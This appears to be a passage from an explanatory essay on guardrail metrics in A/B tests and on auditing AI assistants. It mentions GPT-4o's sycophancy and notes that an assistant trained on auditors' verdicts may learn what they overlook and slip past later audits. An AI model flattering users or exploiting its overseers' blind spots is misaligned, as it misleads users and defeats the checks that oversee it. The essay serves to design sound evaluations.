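Finding a blind spot doesn't help if the team still releases whatever raises the old metric. The team can add a guardrail metric, which a change must not make much worse, however much it improves the main metric. Bing used sessions per user as a guardrail when it judged gains in revenue.

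A team usually sets the largest decline it would tolerate and releases the change only if the data rule out anything worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reports simulations in which tests designed with 80% power passed about 79% of harmless changes and about 5% of changes whose decline was exactly at the limit.

Each added guardrail makes it more likely that a good change will fail by chance. With five independent guardrails at 80% power, a harmless change passes all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 96% power, which takes around 80% more users. A team that can't get that many users may relax the limits until the guardrails no longer protect anything. The instruction-following check in Anthropic's study of automated researchers was too small to protect much.

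Extra metrics are worth adding only if they catch something the existing ones miss. A thumbs-down rate adds little to the handover rate, but tracking repeat contact within a week would catch some customers who left silently and came back. A monthly audit would also catch some who left silently and didn't come back.

Testers can notice a problem before anyone has a metric for it, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If their objection is vague, the team can pause the release and run a small test of the concern, which takes the objection seriously without giving every tester a veto. For sycophancy, the team could collect accounts of quarrels in which independent readers think the writer was wrong, and count how often each version of the model takes the writer's side. If the old version does so half the time and the new one three-quarters of the time, about 55 accounts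 per version would be enough to detect the difference. If the team also records which objections turn out to be right, it will learn how much weight to give later ones.

### Protecting the audit

An audit stops being independent evidence once anyone optimizes against it. Part of the resulting error is due to chance. If a team audits 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 30%, using 400 conversations for each, and keeps the one with the best result, that version will appear to fail only about 26% of the time. Auditing it again on new conversations removes this error.

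If a team has trained the assistant on auditors' verdicts, the assistant may have learned what those auditors overlook, and a new audit by the same people will miss the same things. Since T-Tech's team built its reviewers' findings into the reward, a later review based on the same list of mistakes would partly measure how well the training worked. To judge the result, a team needs a check that it used neither to train the assistant nor to choose a version. Anthropic's researchers, for example, kept the Petri results out of their choice of methods. It also helps to choose which conversations to audit only after they have ended, so that neither the staff nor the assistant can treat them differently.

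Protecting users' privacy can make auditing harder. Anthropic's privacy rules, for example, slowed the search for the server faults. A company can ask users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which creates the same kind of uncertainty as unanswered phone calls. It can also audit some outcomes without reading conversations, such as by checking payment records to see whether a refund arrived. But when a user has asked a chatbot whether to leave her husband, no such record exists, and the company can learn how the advice turned out only if she is willing to say.
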